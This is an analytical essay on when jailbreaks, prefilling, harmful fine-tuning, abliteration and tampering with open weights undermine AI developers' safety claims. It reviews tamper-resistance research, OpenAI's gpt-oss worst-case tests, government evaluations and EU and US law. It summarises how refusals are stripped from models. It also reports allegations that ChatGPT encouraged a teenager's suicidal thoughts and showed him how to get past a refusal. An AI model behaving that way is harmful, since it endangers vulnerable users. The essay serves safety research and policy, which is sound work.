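Software companies receive many reports of supposed security flaws that work only if the attacker already controls the computer. Such an attack doesn't show that an outsider could gain that control. Microsoft programmer Raymond Chen has discussed these reports for years on his blog, *The Old New Thing*, in posts titled "It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway." The line comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a character about to be thrown out of a spaceship explains the problem with his escape plan.

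Microsoft applies a formal version of this principle in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*. It asks whether a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough to justify an update. A security boundary separates parts of a system with different levels of trust. For example, Windows must stop an ordinary program from taking over the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not promise to stop an administrator from doing so, because administrators already control the machine's security.

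The principle applies well to a developer's own engineers. An engineer who can read and change the weights could already remove the refusals or copy the file. If she edits a copy and it then describes how to make a weapon, she hasn't found a flaw in the public safeguards, because the refusals were never meant to stop someone with her access. She might still learn something about the model from the experiment.

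Chen's argument applies less well to prefilling by customers. A customer who can write the opening of an answer gains nothing when the model repeats his words, but he may not be able to write the rest. If the model adds correct instructions that he didn't know, he gains something new, whereas the attackers in Chen's posts typically end up with powers they already had. If the developer says it withholds those instructions from customers, the prefilled answer has crossed the boundary that the developer claimed to maintain.

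The owner of a computer chooses whom to trust as its administrator, and the administrator is responsible for what happens to it. A company that sells prefilling may give access to anyone who opens an account, and the people a weapon would hurt have no say in who gets that access. If a developer checked its customers' identities and offered prefilling to only a few of them, they would be more like administrators, and the developer would have a better case for excluding their use of it from its safety claim.

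Microsoft's test supports counting at least some of FAR.AI's fine-tuning results. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed customers to train models but tried to screen out harmful data. Permission to train didn't include permission to defeat the screening, so getting past it violated the intent of a security feature, whatever the companies called it. Google had no such screening before training. The attack on Gemini is therefore evidence of a missing safeguard more than a broken one, which is hardly better for Google.

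Microsoft also has a category for "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but aren't guaranteed to stop them. Bypassing one does not by itself oblige the company to issue an update. A developer could put refusal training in this category and rely on filters and account checks as the boundary. That would be an honest way to exclude many results, as long as the developer didn't also advertise the refusals as what makes the model safe.

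### Testing an object and changing it

Philosophers call a property such as fragility a "disposition", meaning that an object can have it without ever displaying it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody drops it. On the obvious definition, an object is fragile if it would break when struck.

C. B. Martin showed in "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) that this definition fails when the test changes the object. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead until then.

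David Lewis proposed a repair in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). Roughly, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would combine with the test to cause the response. The dead wire has no such property until the device gives it one, so it fails this condition. Likewise, if a blow first turned a tough cup into brittle glass and then shattered it, the breakage would not show that the original cup was fragile.

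A language model's weights correspond to the glass's structure. Fine-tuning replaces them before anyone makes the harmful request. When the retrained copy complies, the new weights cause the answer, so its compliance doesn't show that the old weights were disposed to comply. In FAR.AI's tests, the original models refused almost everything, and nothing that happened after the training changes that.

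One common method of fine-tuning is harder to classify. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, which the computer combines with them. The original weights are still there, just as the dead wire is still there when Martin's device is attached to it, but the combined numbers produce the answer. The addition therefore seems to belong with the changes that make a different object.

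Prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, does not change the weights. The released model generates every token after that opening, so a harmful result shows that the model was already disposed to continue that kind of opening with harmful text. Prefilling is more like giving the same model an unusual input than like replacing the model.

A defender of the model could reply that prefilling interferes with a different disposition, the disposition to refuse. Alexander Bird described this kind of interference in "Dispositions and Antidotes" (1998). A person who swallows poison and quickly takes an antidote may survive, but the substance was still poisonous. The antidote interrupted the process that would have led to death. Similarly, a harmful request would normally lead to a refusal, and the attacker interrupts that process by writing the opening words of the model's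 answer. The model may still be fully disposed to refuse the plain request.

This reply is correct, but it supports only a claim about plain requests. With the same weights, the model in the worked example gives harmful answers to 0.09 percent of plain requests and 90 percent of prefilled ones. A developer could truthfully claim a rate below 0.1 percent on plain requests, but it would be false to claim that the model would not write weapon instructions regardless of the text it had to continue.

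Bird's idea also applies to the filters around a model. A classifier that blocks a harmful answer acts as an antidote to the model's disposition to write it, so the same weights can be safe enough to sell in a product with the classifier but too dangerous in one without it.

### What cheap retraining reveals

A retrained copy is a different model, but how easily it can be made is a fact about the original. An unmagnetised iron bar, unlike a piece of wood, is easy to magnetise. Similarly, a model that refuses every harmful request may need very little training to become one that complies.

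In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. Ten examples are too few to teach a model chemistry, so the knowledge must have been there already, and safety training had mainly changed whether the model used it. A retrained copy can therefore be good evidence of what the original knows even when it is poor evidence of what the original would do. Murphy and colleagues conclude from this that developers should assess every model that customers can fine-tune as if it would help with any request to the best of its ability.

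If a little fine-tuning is enough to remove a model's refusals, that also suggests its safety training was shallow, particularly when prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it) works on the same model. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning changed a model's word probabilities most at the start of its answers, where safety training had also changed them most. If refusal depends mostly on the opening words, an attacker can get past it with little work by supplying those words or retraining the model to write different ones.

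Refusals may take little training to remove partly because language models are adaptable in general, and not only because safety training is shallow. Fine-tuning can also quickly change a model's tone or the format of its answers, and nobody concludes that the model had learned its old tone badly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could take a harmless habit that a model follows as consistently as it refuses, and measure how much training it takes to remove each. If the refusals disappeared much sooner, the safety training would be unusually shallow, but if both disappeared at about the same rate, the result would mostly reflect the method of training.

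How much retraining matters depends on what the developer claimed. If an attacker can cheaply retrain a model to help people make weapons, that counts against a claim that the model has deeply learned not to, because that claim is about how hard the learned behavior is to remove. It does not contradict a claim about how often the model complies as released.

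## Do changes made to published weights count against the developer?

A company that retrains a model for a customer can still withdraw the new version or filter its answers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain or edit a copy in private, and the developer may never find out.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the filters, and no company sees their requests or can close their accounts. The only protection left is what the developer built into the weights, usually refusal training.

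Developers also cannot recall weights once they have published them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, notes in an article for CTC West Point, a counterterrorism research centre, that nobody could do this to an open-weight model.

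Developers can't repair old copies either. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every plain harmful request they sent. A jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier version then worked unchanged on all of them. DeepSeek could block this jailbreak on its own service, but anyone who has already downloaded V4-Pro can keep a copy on which it works. Even warning businesses that use a model would be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

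Hadley still supports publishing weights because it gives organisations privacy and control, and because it lets countries without a leading AI company run capable systems themselves. He objects to developers publishing a model without finding out how it behaves after someone removes its protections.

### How little it takes to remove refusals

In many safety-trained models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal signals, and a small change to the weights can suppress it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains this technique, called abliteration. Like cheap retraining, abliteration uncovers knowledge that was already in the published weights.

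Abliteration can make a model less capable. Hadley writes that the results are uncertain for the largest models, although researchers have demonstrated it on one with a trillion weights. His organisation tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two were altered copies that third parties had made and posted on ordinary download sites, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Falcon3, an unaltered open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude. An open model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one until somebody edits it.

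### Whose product is the altered copy?

One view is that an altered model is a new product, and whoever altered it is responsible for what it does. The original developer published weights that refused harmful requests, and someone else changed them and distributed the result, often under a new name. If developers had to answer for everything anyone did to their weights, it's hard to see how they could publish a capable model at all. Hadley also wants the companies that store and run altered models to take some responsibility, including by checking customers who run them at scale. Who is legally responsible is a separate question.

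The opposing view is that changes should count, because someone is practically certain to alter published weights. One skilled person can remove a popular model's refusals and post the result, and after that nobody else needs the skill. A safety claim that covers only the unaltered weights is therefore of little use in judging the risk from people who want to cause harm, since they can download the altered version. Hadley calls technology "insecure by construction" if a determined person can remove its protections over a weekend.

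An altered model's dangerous abilities may come from the developer or from the person who altered it. Someone who only removes the refusals uncovers abilities the developer put there, but someone who spends months teaching the model virology has added a good deal themselves. Similarly, if a publisher prints a dangerous recipe in a book and glues the pages together, a reader who steams them apart has altered the book, but the publisher still supplied the recipe. The publisher could fairly disown a recipe that the reader wrote on a blank page.

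It also matters whether the claim is about the model or about the decision to publish it. "This model refuses requests for weapons" can remain true of the original weights whatever happens to the copies. "This model is safe to publish" has to take the copies into account, because publication is what makes them possible. A claim of that kind would extend the earlier formula:

**For every W′ in R(W, b) and every x in D: P(H(y) = 1 | x, W′) ≤ e**

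R(W, b) is the set of weights that someone can reach from the published weights W with a budget b of data, computing and expertise. The set contains only the original model when the budget is zero, and almost any model when the budget is large enough to train a new one from scratch, in which case no developer could satisfy the claim. The developer has to choose a budget between these extremes, and tampering experiments help show how small a budget is enough to make the claim false.

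### Refusals that are meant to survive tampering

Removing a model's refusals seems to take very few resources. Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Six were kinds of deliberately harmful retraining, two retrained the model on harmless data, and one changed the model's internal signals while it ran. For each model and attack, a program searched 40 settings for the most harmful result that left the model's general abilities largely intact. Without that condition, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 59 to 18 percent.

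Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance under the attack that worked best on each. Training a model to respond to a jailbreak was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The most resistant was trained against simulated attacks, using a method called TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18 percent on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Another method, CRL, reduced the damage from harmless retraining but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

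Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's score after the attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Under the full-strength attack, both defences they tuned this way still allowed scores of at least 0.82. A developer might therefore be able to claim that a few bad examples in a business's own data won't undo the refusals, but not that the refusals will survive someone who wants to remove them.

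Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM, two methods built to withstand retraining, often failed against abliteration and prefilling, so developers who claim tamper resistance based on one kind of attack need to name that attack. Developers of such defences have often been too optimistic even about retraining. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, observed that developers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

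### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals reveals little. O'Brien and colleagues filtered weapons-related biology out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. These made up 8 to 10 percent of all documents. A less strict version sent some of them to a trained classifier, which could put harmless ones back.

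The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of other abilities. They then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had left out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

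To get dangerous help from such a model, an attacker has to supply the missing biology, so the altered copy is more plausibly the attacker's own product. But supplying it may be easy. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. A search tool could also supply such passages, although a person with that tool could read them without the model. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's handling of these passages helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so 10,000 steps is a lot only in comparison with earlier defences.

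Researchers disagree about whether filtering itself caused the resistance. Different sets of weights can compute the same answers but respond differently to further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rearranging an unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers reproduces the apparent resistance of a filtered model with little compute. Filtering may therefore add little or no resistance of its own. If so, a count of training steps partly measures how the weights are arranged and doesn't reliably measure what the model has never learned.

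Other recent work is more favourable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made a model worse at medical text. To restore normal performance in a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the model was small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

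Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered the training data" unless the developer also specifies which subjects it filtered out, how strict the filter was and how much retraining the result withstood.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

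Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This description sets the budget b in the extended formula.

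The researchers first retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained it in biology, with a web browser and expert material, and in hacking, with puzzles from security competitions. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

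According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of the two questions behind the test was whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability, the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached that level, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

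The second question was whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the best of the open models, and in outside tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competing models, so gpt-oss probably added less than this comparison suggests.

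The estimate of what an attacker could achieve may still be too low. The researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets, but this mild filtering seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

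OpenAI published an attempt to remove gpt-oss's guardrails in 2025, though Hadley wrote a year later that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had done this. OpenAI's test is a good example for other developers because it specifies an attacker, a budget and a result that critics can challenge. Making gpt-oss answer a harmful question doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since its researchers assumed that this would happen. A critic would have to show that an attacker within the stated budget could reach High capability, or that the altered model gave attackers much more than they already had.

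### How "no worse than what is available" ages

Suppose C measures what attackers can do with altered copies of a new model, and B measures what they can do with the open models that already exist. A developer who says that the new model is no worse than what is available, or only slightly worse, is claiming:

**C − B ≤ d**

Here d is a small allowed increase. The claim doesn't limit C itself. If existing models can already help someone make a weapon, a new model that helps just as much satisfies the claim.

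B can rise quickly. About three months after OpenAI published gpt-oss, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat it on seven of the eight tests in a comparison by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. This reduced the added risk from gpt-oss, much as a jailbreak's severity score can fall when other models improve. C can also rise, because people keep inventing better tools and training methods, and the old weights remain available. A test from 2025 therefore can't show what attackers could do with the same weights in 2027.

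Small increases also add up. If 20 releases each raise the best open model's score by two points, the score rises by 40 points, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase from each release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how fast the baseline can rise. In its simulated network attack, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, reached step 11 of 32 on average. Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

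OpenAI's first question is meant to set an absolute limit, but that limit may depend partly on which models are already available. In biology, High capability means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", or more help than they would otherwise have had. If "otherwise" includes every open model already published, the threshold rises as those models improve. A developer could prevent this by always using the same baseline, such as a novice with a search engine and no AI.

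### What jailbreak rates show about Chinese open models

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models since 2025. The first evaluation, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, showed the starkest contrast in safeguards. CAISI (2026) assessed only the abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered both abilities and safeguards.

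| Model, and when the results were published | Abilities | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | DeepSeek's best model was behind the best US model on almost every test | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models | No results reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop exploits |
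| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well below the leading models in hacking, but above GLM-5.2 | Did not stop it attempting exploits or offensive operations |

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious hacking requests, using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed. But the model never refused on ten other tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. A low jailbreak rate on the first test would be very misleading about how much help a hacker could get.

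The comparison with US models also depends on the setup. CAISI tested the closed US models with their companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models from downloaded weights without adding filters. This fairly compares what people get when they use a US product or host a Chinese model themselves, but not how well the companies trained their models to refuse, because filters may account for part of the difference. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

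Jailbreak rates are much less useful for judging what an attacker could do with the weights. The US models in the 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, whose refusals OpenAI had already reduced to nearly zero by retraining it. An attacker who did the same would remove most of the apparent safety advantage of a well-guarded American open model over a poorly guarded Chinese one. CAISI calls its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 a "lower bound" for this reason, and did not test copies without refusals. A high jailbreak rate shows that even people with little skill can misuse a model, but publishing the weights may still be unsafe when the rate is low.

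A commentary in Just Security cites DeepSeek's weak safeguards in arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. These weak safeguards are a good reason for a business not to put an unfiltered DeepSeek model on its website, where customers can only send it messages. They are a weaker reason to treat Chinese weights as more dangerous than American ones when users are willing to alter them. To compare that danger, CAISI would have to remove the refusals from each open model, give every model the same further training and tools, and measure what each could then do.

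## Can a developer exclude misuse it could foresee?

A developer that forbids a use in its terms often still has a legal duty to guard against that use if it could have foreseen that people would ignore the ban. How far the duty goes depends on the law and on what the user did to the product.

### Two terms in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) specifies in its instructions, technical documents, and promotional or sales material. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

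Because advertising helps define a chatbot's purpose, a provider that promotes one for every purpose would struggle to rely on a narrow purpose in its terms. Misuse can be foreseeable whether or not the provider forbids it. People try to jailbreak every popular chatbot, so a developer could hardly call jailbreaking in general unforeseeable, though a particular technique might be. Recital 65, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to uses that people can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour". That might not cover a technique that took experts 600 hours to find, at least until someone publishes it.

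Most of the duties that depend on these two terms apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The table combines Recital 65 with the risk-management rules in the European Commission's *Article 9*.

| Provider's duty | Intended purpose | Foreseeable misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify and analyse foreseeable risks | Yes | In Recital 65, but not in Article 9 |
| Estimate and evaluate risks | Yes | Yes |
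| Adopt measures against the risks | Yes | Unclear |
| Test that the system performs consistently | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Describe the risks in the instructions | Yes | Yes |

Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must adopt measures against foreseeable misuse. One paragraph requires measures only for risks identified under the intended purpose, but a later paragraph also refers to risks that the provider has evaluated. Recital 65 supports the broader reading. It encourages providers to consider giving a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, but says they shouldn't have to. This is a large concession to providers of language models, since developers teach refusals through extra training. A provider might be able to rely on filters and warnings instead.

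### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change either definition. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

It also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by marketing a system for that purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent such output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

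These are the Act's most direct rules on jailbreaks. The accompanying recital lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. One successful jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that a provider broke the law. A provider that left a reported, repeatable jailbreak unfixed would be in a much weaker legal position, and a ban in its terms of use probably wouldn't be enough.

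The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification". Removing the refusals from an open-weight model can change its behaviour greatly but take little work with ready-made tools. If "significant" refers to the effect, the altered copy falls outside this part of the ban, but if it refers to the effort, the original provider might still be responsible. The recital makes some allowance for open releases, because a provider's corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how it distributed the system. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the provider might be able to do little more than fix later versions and warn the companies that host the old one.

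The Act gives a provider's exclusion legal effect in at least one place. If a customer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes over as its provider. The original provider then has to supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. CEE Legal Matters gives the hypothetical example of Microsoft forbidding the use of its Copilot assistant to screen job applications. A company that used Copilot for screening anyway might become a provider without realising it. Microsoft's exclusion would determine which company had to do the compliance work, but it wouldn't make Copilot better at judging applicants.

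### Who answers for a modified general-purpose model?

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

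Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. How robust is sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model. Signatories must also test their safeguards under such pressure, to the extent that they rely on them when judging the remaining risk acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that possible safeguards include refusal training and opening access in stages.

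A signatory that publishes its weights must therefore account for retraining by others. But "sufficiently" has the same weakness here as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Code doesn't specify how many expert hours or how large a retraining budget the safeguards must withstand, so a critic with a working attack can't easily tell whether the company has broken its commitment.

A person who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider too. According to the law firm CMS in *General-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties usually cover only the modification, but anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk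 model crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

People who remove refusals will almost never reach this threshold. A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is:

**6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

Retraining a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵, the threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is more than 500,000 times what the retraining takes. Removing the refusals could still greatly increase the risk, so the rule of thumb and the test behind it can lead to different results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. The original developer will therefore usually be the only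 provider with safety duties under these rules, which is a good reason for the Code to require it to plan for retraining.

### Misuse and alteration in American product liability

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and it concerns compensation for harm that has already happened. Manufacturers used to defend themselves by pointing to a product's intended use. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it didn't make cars to collide. A federal appeals court held that the company still had to take reasonable care to design cars that protect people in a crash, because crashes are foreseeable.

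Under California's standard jury instructions, a company that blames misuse or modification must prove that it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Showing that the user broke a rule doesn't prove either point.

New York courts have favored manufacturers more when someone disables a safety feature. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastics moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for the alteration, even if it was foreseeable. The court has since limited this rule. In 1986, it allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable guard because the manufacturer might have deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998),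 a case about a meat grinder, it held that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard even if the design was sound.

An open-weight model stripped of its refusals resembles the moulding machine, because someone other than the developer has removed the protection. But many developers publish weights so that people can change them, which is closer to the forklift. A customer who uses an interface sold by the developer to write the start of the model's answer hasn't altered anything. These comparisons are speculative, because American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product.

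### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

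In its formal answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed any harm at least partly on misuse and on unauthorised and unforeseeable use. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

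Only the referrals to help can show that a safeguard worked, because Adam's breach of the terms is evidence about what he did, not about how the product behaved. Even the referrals don't show that the safeguard worked well enough, since the family's complaint is about what ChatGPT wrote in the rest of the conversations.

Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way the company had programmed it to act. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot indicated how he could get past a refusal. If that is true, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the workaround.

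On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. People could encounter this weakness without trying to bypass the safeguards. But the post came out months after Adam's death, so it doesn't establish what the company knew beforehand.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the case be coordinated with a dozen similar ones, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on OpenAI's misuse defence.

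OpenAI has also relied on foreseeability in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The strength of that argument depends on whether his conversations gave any sign of the plan.

### Forbidding a use and guarding against it

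Terms of use let a developer close an abuser's account and warn honest customers, and they may affect how a court divides the blame. But they only change what users are allowed to do, so the model remains as capable of harm as before.

Forbidding an input can make people send it less often, but it doesn't lower the probability of harm when somebody does. The developer also needs evidence that people do send it less often. For example, a rule that teenagers need a parent's permission protects very few of them if nobody checks ages or asks the parents. To get the evidence that a safety claim needs, the developer could estimate how many teenagers use the product without permission, then test how the product responds to them.

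Terms are even less relevant to the victims of a weapon or a cyberattack, who never agreed to them. The EU's new product liability directive also stops manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective.

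### Altered copies in California and New York

California nearly made developers responsible for some copies of their models that other people had altered. SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This duty would have extended to derivatives, including copies that others had retrained. But anyone who spent more than $10 million on a sufficiently large retraining run would have become the developer of a new model.

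Developers of open models objected strongly. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that no developer could predict every use of its model. She also feared that requiring models to have a way to be shut down would scare people away from building on open ones. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared the bill to holding the maker of an electric motor liable when someone puts the motor in a bomb.

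The final bill addressed some of this criticism. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety. But a developer can't supervise copies on other people's computers, so it would have had to take that care before publishing the model, by testing what an altered copy could do or by leaving dangerous knowledge out. If neither gave enough protection, the only careful choice might have been not to publish. The critics were therefore right that the bill could have stopped some open releases, though its supporters could reply that a model shouldn't be open if altered copies pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

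Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and has applied since January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must state its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, much as a model card does. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not impose a general duty to take care over altered copies.

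SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law doesn't count a risk from information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous answers from its model on the grounds that a competitor's jailbroken model gives the same ones. Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks has no such rule.

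New York's legislature initially went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could be responsible for harm caused by another person if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the person's actions were a reasonably foreseeable and probable result of that conduct, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

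### Claims that are true but misleading

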